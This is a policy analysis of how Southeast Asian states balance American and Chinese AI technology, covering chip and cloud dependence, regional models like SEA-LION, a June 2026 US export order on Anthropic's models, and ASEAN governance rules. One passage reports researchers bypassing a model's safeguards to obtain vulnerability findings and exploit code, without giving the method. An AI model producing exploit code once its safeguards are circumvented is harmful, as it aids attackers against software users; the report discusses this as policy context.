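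Malaysia has since kept the principle but narrowed its demands. New American rules on chip exports raised the issue again in late 2026. According to The Star's *Pragmatic approach needed in trade with US and China, says Anwar* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 30 November that Malaysia was not yet in a position to be rigid when trading with the US or China. His government is willing to meet American compliance requirements on chips but rejects restrictions on other countries' companies operating in Malaysia.

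Local industry supports this position. In The Star's *‘Malaysia must stay neutral on chips issue’* (2026), Wong Siew Hai, who heads the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, praised the prime minister for protecting the country's autonomy and said Malaysia should ask the United States to specify which chips it considers critical. A narrow definition would leave most of the trade unaffected, but a broad one could make it hard for Malaysia to comply with American rules while still treating Chinese companies equally.

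Malaysia would suffer unusually badly from losing either American technology or Chinese business. According to Wong and colleagues, it does 13 percent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, and electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3 percent of its exports. Anwar's "not yet" puts Malaysia nearer to the states that, in Goh's terms, hedge out of necessity.

### The Philippines and the protests against Pax Silica

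The Philippines has a defense treaty with the United States and a maritime dispute with China, so it has less reason than its neighbors to keep an equal distance from both. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in April 2026, adding technology to its existing alliance. Singapore, which has no defense treaty with the United States, also signed but gives mostly business reasons.

The Philippines also stands to gain an industrial zone of about 4,000 acres for AI and advanced manufacturing, which the two governments plan for New Clark City, north of Manila. Supporters hope the zone will move the country into more valuable parts of the chip industry.

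Farmers' groups objected almost immediately, in April, to converting farmland and coastal land, and one of them, Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas, called the zone a "massive sellout". A coalition of scientists and environmental groups warned that the country would export raw minerals while the better-paid work stayed abroad. Protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August, and progressive groups held larger protests before the ASEAN summit in mid-November, which President Trump attended. Police used force against the November protesters. KAPATID, a group that supports political prisoners, said that arrests on a single day had raised their number from 551 to 857.

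The protesters' complaints concern land, water, minerals, foreign troops and sovereignty. They have little to do with testing or restricting AI systems, and they are not expressions of support for China. Still, they make it politically harder for a Philippine government to give Washington everything it wants.

In a dispute over jurisdiction in May, Joshua Bingcang, the president of the state agency that manages the site, said the Philippines had refused requests from the United States for its law to apply in the zone and its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. If Bingcang's account is right, even an ally that had already joined could refuse a major American request and keep the project without needing a Chinese alternative.

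### Vietnam, Brunei, Thailand and Timor-Leste

Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement through its chargé d'affaires in Beijing, who runs the embassy when there is no ambassador. Laos sent a deputy prime minister to the July ceremony, and Indonesia sent a senior economic minister. The lower rank of Vietnam's signatory may reflect caution or a busy calendar, so it is weak evidence of Vietnam's position.

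Signing a general agreement on AI governance requires Vietnam to trust China with very little, which fits its earlier choice to exclude Chinese suppliers from 5G but cooperate with China in other areas. Vietnam also looks beyond the United States and China. Wong and colleagues note that in March 2026 it signed an agreement with Russia's state nuclear company for two reactors, when many governments in the region were seeking reliable electricity for data centers.

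Brunei sent its minister of transport and infocommunications to sign. It has not publicly explained the decision, so it is hard to tell whether Brunei sees WAICO as a counterweight to ties with Washington or as a useful forum it had no reason to refuse.

Thailand is the largest ASEAN economy not known to belong to either group. Yet the International Monetary Fund, as cited by Starr, ranks it third in net exports of AI-related hardware, just ahead of Malaysia, and Wong and colleagues describe a mature electronics and electric vehicle sector with a sizable Chinese presence. Thailand may be staying out deliberately to avoid offending either customer, or no one in the government may have had the time or authority to decide. Outsiders could not tell neutrality, hedging and indecision apart unless the government refused an offer or explained its position.

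There is even less evidence about Timor-Leste, ASEAN's newest member, and its absence from both lists does not show that it has a strategy.

### Is hedging the right word for Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar?

Cambodia and Laos joined WAICO at its founding and gave similar reasons. *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), from the Cambodian state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, cites digital transformation and international cooperation on new technologies. *Laos becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*, from the Vientiane Times, uses almost the same terms. Neither article mentions Pax Silica, the United States or any wish to balance one partner against another.

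Wong and colleagues argue that for these two countries "hedging matters far less than their capacity building". Both have small digital economies and struggle to attract and keep people who can build or run AI systems. China's offer of training places is useful to them however relations between the United States and China develop. A ministry with too few engineers to operate a second supplier's systems also gains nothing from having that supplier.

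Cambodia and Laos are most simply described as accepting help from the power that offers it. They are not clearly hedging, since they have shown no fallback in AI. Bandwagoning is also too strong a word, because signing a loosely worded agreement does not commit them to Chinese technology. The case for calling them hedgers would be stronger if Washington offered training and computing power on similar terms and they accepted that too.

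Myanmar has even fewer options. The United States imposed sanctions on its military after the 2021 coup, which makes close cooperation with American technology companies difficult. Its WAICO signature is therefore weak evidence of which side it would prefer if it could choose freely.

### What regional elites prefer

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore runs an annual survey, *The State of Southeast Asia*, of people who work in government, business, universities, the media and civil society. The results therefore reflect the opinions of a well-informed minority rather than the public. In one question, respondents choose which power ASEAN should align with if it had to pick one.

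In the 2024 edition, with 1,994 respondents, 50.5 percent chose China and 49.5 percent the United States. In 2025, with 2,023 respondents, 52.3 percent chose the United States and 47.7 percent China. The regional average has stayed close to an even split, but countries differ widely. In both years, more than 70 percent of respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia chose China, while more than 80 percent in the Philippines chose the United States.

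Those three results match the groups that the governments joined in 2026. Vietnam does not fit, since most of its respondents chose the United States but its government signed the WAICO agreement. The question also forces a choice that most of these governments are trying to avoid, and it concerns alignment in general, so someone who would side with China over trade might still prefer American chips. The survey helps explain why an ASEAN consensus for either bloc is unlikely, but it does not reliably predict what a ministry will buy.

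### Strategy, drift and company purchases

Companies choose much of a country's AI technology, and their choices often differ from what the government's agreements would suggest. A data center campus on the Indonesian island of Batam is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia processors in early 2027. Wong and colleagues report that Firmus Technologies, an Australian company, will operate it and that Singapore-based DayOne is helping to develop it. Indonesia, a founder of WAICO, supplies the land and power. The country will thus host a very large stock of American chips, at least as much because investors were looking for a site as because of any plan in Jakarta to offset its ties with China.

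The same caution applies to Chinese models. Wong and colleagues say they are considerably cheaper and that Chinese companies lead in applying AI to manufacturing and logistics. If a factory in Penang chooses one for its price, that choice is not evidence of Malaysian foreign policy. Thousands of such decisions can leave a country with suppliers from both sides, or dependent on one, without anyone having planned it.

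This accidental variety gives some protection. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to American nationals. A company in Jakarta or Bangkok that already used a second model would have had an easier time until Washington lifted the order, whether it had chosen that model as a backup or for its price.

If the United States or China objects, a government with a strategy already knows which ties it will defend and what it would give up to keep them, while one that has merely accumulated suppliers has to work this out under pressure. Singapore has prepared a response and avoided having to use it. Malaysia backed down over Huawei in 2025 and is now trying to defend a narrower position. Indonesia has yet to say what it would do if the United States insisted that it could not be part of both AI ecosystems.

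## How much does the region depend on imported chips, clouds and models?

Southeast Asia imports nearly all the processors that run advanced AI, rents much of its computing power from American and Chinese companies, and builds most of its own language models on foreign ones. In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan argues that dependence becomes a vulnerability when a customer cannot replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption. By that standard, the region is most exposed in chips and least exposed in models, although foreign users did lose access to models overnight in June 2026.

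### Chips and cloud regions

No public count breaks down Southeast Asia's AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run models, by maker. Evidence from individual sites suggests that Nvidia is the main supplier. For example, the Nvidia campus planned for Batam will have a capacity of 360 megawatts, according to Wong and colleagues. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, but Malaysia's government backed away from it in 2025.

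Sales figures are a poor measure of how many chips the region imports. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent of its sales there, because companies use Singapore to centralize their invoices and send the hardware elsewhere. Treating the billing figure as local demand would overstate that demand at least ninefold.

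Buyers have more choice in cloud services. By the end of 2025, Amazon had cloud regions, which are clusters of data centers sold as one location, in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Microsoft had them in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and Google in Singapore and Indonesia. Alibaba had them in the same four countries as Amazon and also in the Philippines, where none of the three American companies had one. The American companies also had no full region in Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar or Timor-Leste.

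A list of cloud regions shows which companies are present, but not how much computing power or how many customers each has. It also gives little indication of whose chips they use, since an Asian or Australian cloud company may run only Nvidia hardware. No American company will operate the Batam campus, but it would still need American processors to expand.

### Which models do people use?

The data on models is worse, because most of it comes from companies that can see only their own customers. Anthropic's Economic Index for September 2025 found that Singapore's use of Claude was about 4.6 times what would be expected from its working-age population, while Indonesia's was 0.36 times. In this index, an Indonesian who switched from Claude to DeepSeek would look the same as one who stopped using AI.

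Microsoft estimated that 60.9 percent of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025. This estimate indicates how widely AI is used, but it does not show whose models people were using or whether a bank or ministry could manage without them.

Download counts cover models that people run on their own machines, which these two measures leave out. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes Alibaba's Qwen models as widely used by developers worldwide, and Qwen's downloads far exceed those of its American rivals. But the counts are global, and a single download might serve a million bank customers or sit unused on a student's laptop. Once a company has copied a model onto a private server, outsiders can't see how much the company uses it.

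There is no reliable figure for how Southeast Asian companies divide their AI use between American and Chinese models. Web traffic surveys probably miss much of the Chinese share, and download counts probably exaggerate it.

### How AI Singapore builds SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national research program, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. In December 2023, the government announced S$70 million for the wider language-model program that funds SEA-LION. The money also pays for research and training people.

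A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. To make a regional model, developers can download an existing model's parameters and continue this training on text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other local languages, a step called continued pre-training. They mix in English and computer code so that the model keeps its existing abilities. Then they train it on sample questions and answers so that it follows instructions.

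AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION model from scratch but built all later versions on other developers' models. It trained the first version on about 980 billion tokens. Southeast Asian languages made up about 13 percent of the text, compared with about half a percent for Meta's Llama 2.

| SEA-LION version | Release | Base model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2023 | None | 3 billion and 7 billion |
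| 2 | Mid-2024 | Meta's Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| 3 | Late 2024 | Google's Gemma 2; Meta's Llama 3.1 | 9 billion; 8 billion and 70 billion |
| 4 | August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 | 27 billion |
| 4, Qwen edition | November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | 32 billion |

Adapting Llama 3 took AI Singapore far less computing power than training its own models from scratch. The larger of its first two models took 256 Nvidia processors 22 days to train, while adapting Llama 3 took 64 newer Nvidia processors two days. AI Singapore added 48 billion tokens to the more than 15 trillion that Meta had already used, or about 0.3 percent. This percentage understates the local contribution, since AI Singapore chose those tokens for languages that Llama handled badly, but Meta still did most of the training.

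AI Singapore added Qwen mainly for technical reasons. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, which gave AI Singapore a better starting point for the region's languages. The new edition also splits text into tokens in a way that suits Thai and Burmese, which do not put spaces between words. Alibaba helped with the later stages of training, and AI Singapore supplied more than 100 billion tokens of regional text. A compressed version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

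AI Singapore kept offering the Gemma edition, so it is hard to see the choice as a defection from American technology, as some press coverage did. Within about two years, this small public program had built on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, which is good evidence that states can hedge in their choice of models. The hardware was less varied, since AI Singapore had trained its early versions on Nvidia processors rented from Amazon.

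### Sahabat-AI

In Indonesia, the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and the technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024. They wanted a model that worked well in Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. The first models had 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter version followed in June 2025.

Indonesian developers started with SEA-LION models, which AI Singapore had adapted from Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and trained them further on about 50 billion tokens. For the 9-billion-parameter model, AI Singapore built on Google's Gemma 2, and the Indonesian developers built on AI Singapore's version, so neither had to repeat the earlier training. Both later versions could inherit any weakness in Gemma.

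Ye and Daniels, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, list Sahabat-AI among the projects that Southeast Asian promoters describe as "AI sovereignty". The label is partly deserved, because Indonesian engineers hold the parameters, choose the local training data and can keep the model running if Google withdraws Gemma. They would still need a base model for the next version. Ye and Daniels suggest sharing the cost of regional AI through ASEAN, for example through a proposed language repository to which each member would contribute data. That would improve local training, but the base model would still be imported.

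### The June 2026 access order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter placing both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic would need a license to export, re-export or transfer them, and the controls covered everyone abroad as well as foreign nationals inside the United States.

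Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, early Saturday morning in Jakarta. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Officials were worried about a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the report's examples on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. By Anthropic's account, the order had withheld from foreigners something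 they could already get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check the results.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. That day, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Mythos access for a wider group of American and foreign partners. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Customers in Southeast Asia had no part in negotiating that compromise, though it applied to them.

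There is little public evidence of damage in the region, partly because few banks or hospitals would have built an essential service around a three-day-old model. But some companies were more exposed than they knew. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned about software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. It also called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. An identical order against a model in use for a year could do far more harm.

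In a parliamentary question about the order, a member asked whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier models and, if not, how large a lag would be acceptable. The government replied on 7 July that such models were helpful for advanced research and cybersecurity but made up a small proportion of demand (MDDI, 2026). It did not specify an acceptable lag. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to maintain a range of models from several providers.

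Older models are usually good enough for customer service and office work, but less so for cybersecurity, where a defender whose tools are months behind an attacker's may not find a flaw first. Cybersecurity can therefore account for much of the risk even though it is a small share of demand.

A second American supplier might not have helped with the newest models, because both suppliers would have been subject to the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

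### China's draft limits on model exports

Beijing was also considering restrictions on overseas access to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) described talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

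The draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was milder than the strictest of these options. It added 23 AI-related items to their export catalog. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It also quoted a researcher who said that "core" large models would be prohibited and "important" ones restricted. The reach of the controls would depend largely on how officials applied those two terms.

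How China's proposed export controls would affect foreign users depends mainly on how they access a model. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover websites, apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections that let a company's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Installing a large model on servers outside China could require permission. Exports of open-source technology might qualify for automatic licenses, and the controls would exempt anything already in the public domain.

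Exporters had to start registering transfers the day the draft appeared, before the catalog was final. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. This suggests that Beijing wants its open models to keep spreading but also wants a way to stop particular ones. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries could still change the terms.

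The American order and the Chinese draft therefore affect different customers. Washington cut off users of a model on Anthropic's servers but had no comparable way to disable downloaded copies. Beijing's draft would regulate the transfer of models to machines abroad without affecting online users. A company that uses American models online and Chinese ones offline relies on the more exposed form of access to each country's models, although the Chinese copies it already has would be safe.

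The Chinese commerce ministry wants to prevent the misuse of AI systems that can write and modify malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and the US government acted in June over a similar danger. Hedging protects a buyer when one supplier refuses and the other does not, but both might refuse to supply the models best at finding software flaws.

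### Three versions of a bank's assistant

In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a computer scientist in Singapore, describes a traveler who asks a bank's AI assistant about a suspicious transaction. The assistant is checking the traveler's identity when the model behind it becomes unavailable. A bank in Jakarta could build such an assistant on Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, on a Chinese company's model through a similar API, or on a downloaded copy of Qwen3 that runs on Nvidia processors in the bank's own building.

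An order like the one in June would stop the first assistant at once. The bank could redirect requests to an older Claude model, which Anthropic kept running. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check data rules, customer commitments and test results before switching. If the bank had already made these checks, customers might notice only slower or simpler answers. The Chinese service and the downloaded copy would keep working.

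An American or Chinese supplier of an online AI service could change its license, terms or prices. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A bank that had promised its customers immediate deletion would have to renegotiate, break the promise or use something else.

The downloaded copy is safer here, depending on its license. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 license, which is irrevocable for users who comply with it. Alibaba could put stricter terms on its next model, but the bank could keep using the old one. Gemma 3 came with terms that let Google restrict uses it believes violate the agreement, so open-weight models are not all equally free to use.

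If the United States refused to license new chips for Indonesia, both online assistants would probably keep running on accelerators in other countries, since neither requires the bank to own any. The downloaded copy would also keep running at first, but the bank would struggle to add accelerators as more customers used the assistant, or to replace those that failed. It might have to switch to a smaller model or rent computing power, perhaps from one of the companies it had hoped not to depend on.

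| Event | American online service | Chinese online service | Downloaded Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US access order | Stops; the bank needs a substitute | Continues | Continues |
| China's draft export rules | Continues | Continues | Existing copy continues; later versions may need an export license |
| New license or terms | The bank must accept or leave | The bank must accept or leave | Existing license remains; later versions may differ |
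| No new chips for Indonesia | Probably continues | Probably continues | Continues, but cannot easily grow |

The bank could combine them. Lee suggests using a small model that the organization can run itself for everyday questions, a frontier model for harder ones, and staff for sensitive decisions. If the bank then lost one model, the service would get worse but keep running. This costs more because the bank has to maintain and test two systems, including in Indonesian. Paying more to keep a second supplier would be hedging in the stricter sense, rather than just shopping around.

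### Do open weights end dependence?

Fortune (2026) suggested that the June order could help open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, because users who download a model avoid control by both its developer and governments. This is true of a model already on the user's machine. No foreign official can switch off the Jakarta bank's copy of Qwen3, and the bank can inspect it, modify it and use it for years.

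The claim is much weaker for future models. A downloaded model does not learn about new laws, products or kinds of fraud unless someone supplies the information or trains it further. The bank can connect it to current documents, which solves part of the problem cheaply. But better reasoning usually requires a better base model, and Gradient Flow advised against assuming that every future Chinese model would be open. Several developers in both countries release weights, so the loss of one would be manageable. If both governments restricted their strongest models, the region would have to rely on the models it had already saved.

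Security fixes are harder. Anthropic, working with the US government, took about two weeks to build its new filter, and every user of Fable 5 received it without doing anything. If researchers found a way to make Qwen3 reveal account details, Alibaba could publish a corrected version, but the bank would have to notice, test and install it. If Alibaba didn't publish one, the bank's own engineers would have to write a filter or retrain the model.

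Many organizations in the region lack those engineers. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year, according to Wong and colleagues. Lee wants Singapore to treat open regional models as strategic public goods, with universities, companies and agencies contributing data and safety evaluations. A shared team could fix a flaw in SEA-LION once for hundreds of users. This seems a more realistic use of scarce staff than having each bank or hospital maintain its own model.

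Running models locally also takes electricity. Coal and gas generate about 70 percent of the power in ASEAN's six largest data center markets, and Wong and colleagues partly attribute Indonesia's blackouts in mid-2026 to events in the Middle East. A Jakarta bank that had moved its AI assistant from a foreign cloud to its own building would have avoided disruptions to that cloud but become more exposed to blackouts caused partly by events abroad.

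## What do ASEAN's shared AI rules commit its members to?

ASEAN's members share plenty of guidance on AI but very little AI law. Both of ASEAN's AI guides are voluntary for companies, and its roadmap and safety network rest on political promises. The only binding text is the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which ministers signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. It deals mostly with digital trade, and its AI provisions appear to promise cooperation while letting each government decide what to regulate.

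| Document | Date | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | 2024 | Voluntary | How organizations should manage "traditional" AI |
| Expanded Guide on generative AI | 2025 | Voluntary | Policies for systems that produce text, images and other content |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | 2025 | Voluntary | Governments' work on AI from 2025 to 2030 |
| ASEAN AI Safe declaration | October 2025 | Political commitment | A regional network on AI safety |
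| DEFA | Signed November 2026 | Binding once in force | Digital trade, data, payments, cybersecurity and AI |

### The 2024 guide and its seven principles

ASEAN wrote its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) mainly for organizations that develop or use AI systems. It covers "traditional AI", though its list of definitions doesn't include the term. Its examples include software that screens job applicants, predicts cardiac arrest or recommends products. The guide briefly discusses generative AI, which produces new text or images, and recommends that ASEAN return to it later.

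The guide leaves out military systems, but it is unclear whether it covers dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The phrase "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications" could include or exclude them. This matters for safety because the most capable general models are dual-use almost by definition.

Adoption is voluntary, and national laws take precedence over anything in the guide. Each of its seven principles comes with practical advice:

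| Principle | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and explain its decisions simply |
| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct it |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before deployment, and let people step in or the system disengage |
| Human-centricity | Avoid designs that trick users, and consider the effect on jobs |
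| Privacy and data governance | Collect only necessary data, with consent or another legal basis |
| Accountability and integrity | Make people responsible for the system's decisions, and record errors |
| Robustness and reliability | Test the system in varied conditions before deployment |

Some of this advice is specific. If nobody can explain how a model reached a decision, for example, a company can keep an audit trail, check that the same input gives the same result, and publish a short "model card" on the model's intended uses and performance. But "safety" here mostly means preventing accidents with a particular product, such as a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. The advice would do little to stop someone from using a general-purpose model to help make a biological weapon.

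### Four components, largely from Singapore

ASEAN turns these principles into four areas of work, the first of which is internal governance. A company should decide who is responsible for AI and send riskier projects to more senior people, perhaps through an ethics board. Small companies can skip the board and focus on the risks it would have managed.

The company must also decide how closely people should supervise each system. Operations management covers defining the problem, collecting data, building the model, analyzing its results and monitoring the system in use. The last area, communication, includes telling customers about AI and helping employees adapt to it.

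These four areas have the same names as those in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition appeared in January 2020. ASEAN also adopted Singapore's method for setting the level of human involvement. It changed the principles more. ASEAN has seven, while Singapore's framework had two broad ones: that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric.

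Singapore's influence also shows in the recommended tools, which include its self-assessment guide for companies, its advice on redesigning jobs, and its AI Verify testing framework. Two of the six detailed case studies come from Singapore's government.

The guide also draws on work by UNESCO, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and recommends a risk-management playbook from the US government. Its introduction mentions no Chinese framework. This is weak evidence of a political preference, because Singapore's voluntary framework was a convenient starting point for a voluntary regional one. Still, a company following the guide would find American and European documents more familiar than Chinese ones.

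### Applying the risk method to a bank's assistant

The method starts with the purpose of the system. The company then estimates how severe any harm could be and how likely it is, taking into account how many people the system affects. It also considers whether the harm is reversible, whether the people affected can appeal, and whether human supervision is practical. The result points to one of three arrangements:

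- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI system only makes recommendations, and a person decides.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** the system acts, but a person monitors it and can intervene.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system acts without a person approving or overriding its decisions.

For example, a Jakarta bank's AI assistant that helps customers with suspicious transactions might do three jobs, and the bank should assess each one separately.

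Explaining an unfamiliar charge is low risk, since a customer can usually spot and correct a mistake. The assistant could do this alone, provided the bank discloses that the customer is talking to an AI. Freezing a card is more serious because an error could leave a traveler without money. But a freeze is easy to reverse, and waiting for an employee could give a thief time to empty the account. The bank might let the assistant freeze cards while an employee monitors these decisions and can undo them.

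Refusing to refund a stolen payment could cost a customer a month's wages, so the assistant should only summarize the evidence and an employee should decide. The employee needs enough time to check the summary. ASEAN warns about automation bias, in which people get so used to approving a system's usually correct answers that they miss the occasional error.

The bank should also test whether the assistant makes more mistakes with some customers than others. If it works better in Indonesian than in Javanese, Javanese speakers may lose more refund claims even though the average error rate looks acceptable. The bank would record all this in a risk assessment, for which the guide supplies a template, and review it as the system changes.

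The method helps organize a discussion, but two careful banks could reach different answers because ASEAN sets no numerical thresholds and leaves each sector to define harm. The risk categories also overlap. ASEAN defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability, which covers three of the four possible combinations and leaves no clear place for medium risk. Under a literal reading, a shopping site that often recommends unwanted shoes is a high-risk system, yet the guide uses product recommendations as its example of a system that can run without human approval.

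A more serious limit is that the method assesses how a company uses a model, not everything the model can do. The bank can find out whether its assistant wrongly refuses refunds, but probably not whether the underlying model would help an attacker write malicious software. ASEAN expects developers to give their customers information about training data and bias, but its guide is voluntary, so it gives a bank in Jakarta no right to demand this from Alibaba or Anthropic.

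### Recommendations to governments

The guide makes five recommendations to national governments: train workers, support AI companies and start-ups, invest in research, inform the public about AI, and encourage businesses to use governance tools. Governments could carry out all five without passing an AI law, appointing a regulator, or restricting any product.

At the regional level, ASEAN recommended a working group on AI governance, a collection of case studies, and an adaptation of the guide for generative AI. The working group would help governments that wanted to adopt parts of the guide, consulting industry partners where appropriate, but it could not require any government to adopt anything.

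### Generative AI and frontier risks

The 2024 guide had already listed six risks of generative AI:

- mistakes, and users treating the system as human
- false answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation, fraud and other malicious activity
- infringement of intellectual property
- loss of privacy and confidentiality
- the spread of biases already present in the model

It suggested adapting existing tools, dividing responsibility among the companies involved, and helping people tell AI-generated content from other content.

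The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (2025) builds on that list with policy recommendations under nine headings: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. All nine come from the framework for generative AI that Singapore published in 2024.

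This brings ASEAN's guidance closer to frontier risks, the dangers from the most capable general models. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and incident reporting could help a regulator in Manila learn from a failure in Bangkok. But almost all the developers who would have to do this research or report the most serious incidents are outside the region. The expanded guide is also voluntary, and it sets no level of dangerous capability at which a developer must delay a release.

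The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap covers 2025 to 2030 and is for governments rather than companies. It gives members a common plan for building their policies and skills, but they have no legal obligation to keep up with it.

### ASEAN AI Safe

ASEAN's leaders announced the ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI Safe, at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025. In the founding declaration, ASEAN (2025) reaffirmed a shared interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks". Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, is to host the network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur.

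The declaration is a political commitment and gives the network no regulatory powers, though the support of every leader should help it bring officials together. The network's value will depend heavily on staff, money and access to models. Most other members have nothing comparable to Singapore's AI safety institute, so much of the early expertise will probably have to come from Singapore or from outside the region.

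The network could do useful work without legal powers, such as building shared tests for harmful answers in Thai, Burmese or Tagalog, which a small government would struggle to produce alone. Publishing a critical assessment of a particular American or Chinese model would be harder. If the network followed ASEAN's usual consensus rule, any member that depended on the model's developer could block it.

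### What is known about DEFA

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that it sets common rules on digital trade, cross-border data, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. DEFA is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, around 13 May 2027, and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

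That date may not apply to every member. Before the signing, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement and that other members had their own approval procedures.

Governments negotiated DEFA largely in private. Digital rights, labor and consumer groups complained that they had no access to drafts, according to the Consumers Association of Penang's *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*. Liang's *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they were still asking ASEAN to release the text. After the signing, labor groups again criticized the lack of transparency, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page. Most public accounts of what the agreement requires therefore come from officials, or from forecasts and lobbying that predate the final text.

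#### AI

AI was a modest part of the negotiations from the start. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) put it under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to help regulators keep up with new technology. When the talks ended in May 2026, ASEAN (2026) listed AI as one of several "emerging technologies" in the agreement. At the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as the priority projects.

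Before DEFA was signed, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), expected the treaty's provisions on AI to set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice without binding obligations. In *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), also written before the signing, the digital rights group EngageMedia expected DEFA to encourage alignment with the 2024 guide. If both forecasts were right, members could ignore the voluntary guide without breaking the treaty, even though the treaty is binding.

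#### Data flows and localization

The data provisions could have more effect. Many companies want to move data freely between countries, but some governments require them to keep certain data inside their borders, a policy called data localization. EngageMedia expected DEFA to protect data flows and limit localization, which would conflict with rules in Indonesia and Vietnam.

The effect of a ban on localization would depend largely on its exceptions. EngageMedia described a choice between two existing trade agreements. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) limits localization fairly strictly. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which includes China, has "self-judging" exceptions, which let a government decide for itself whether it needs a restriction. A ban with such exceptions would give companies little protection against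 a government determined to require localization.

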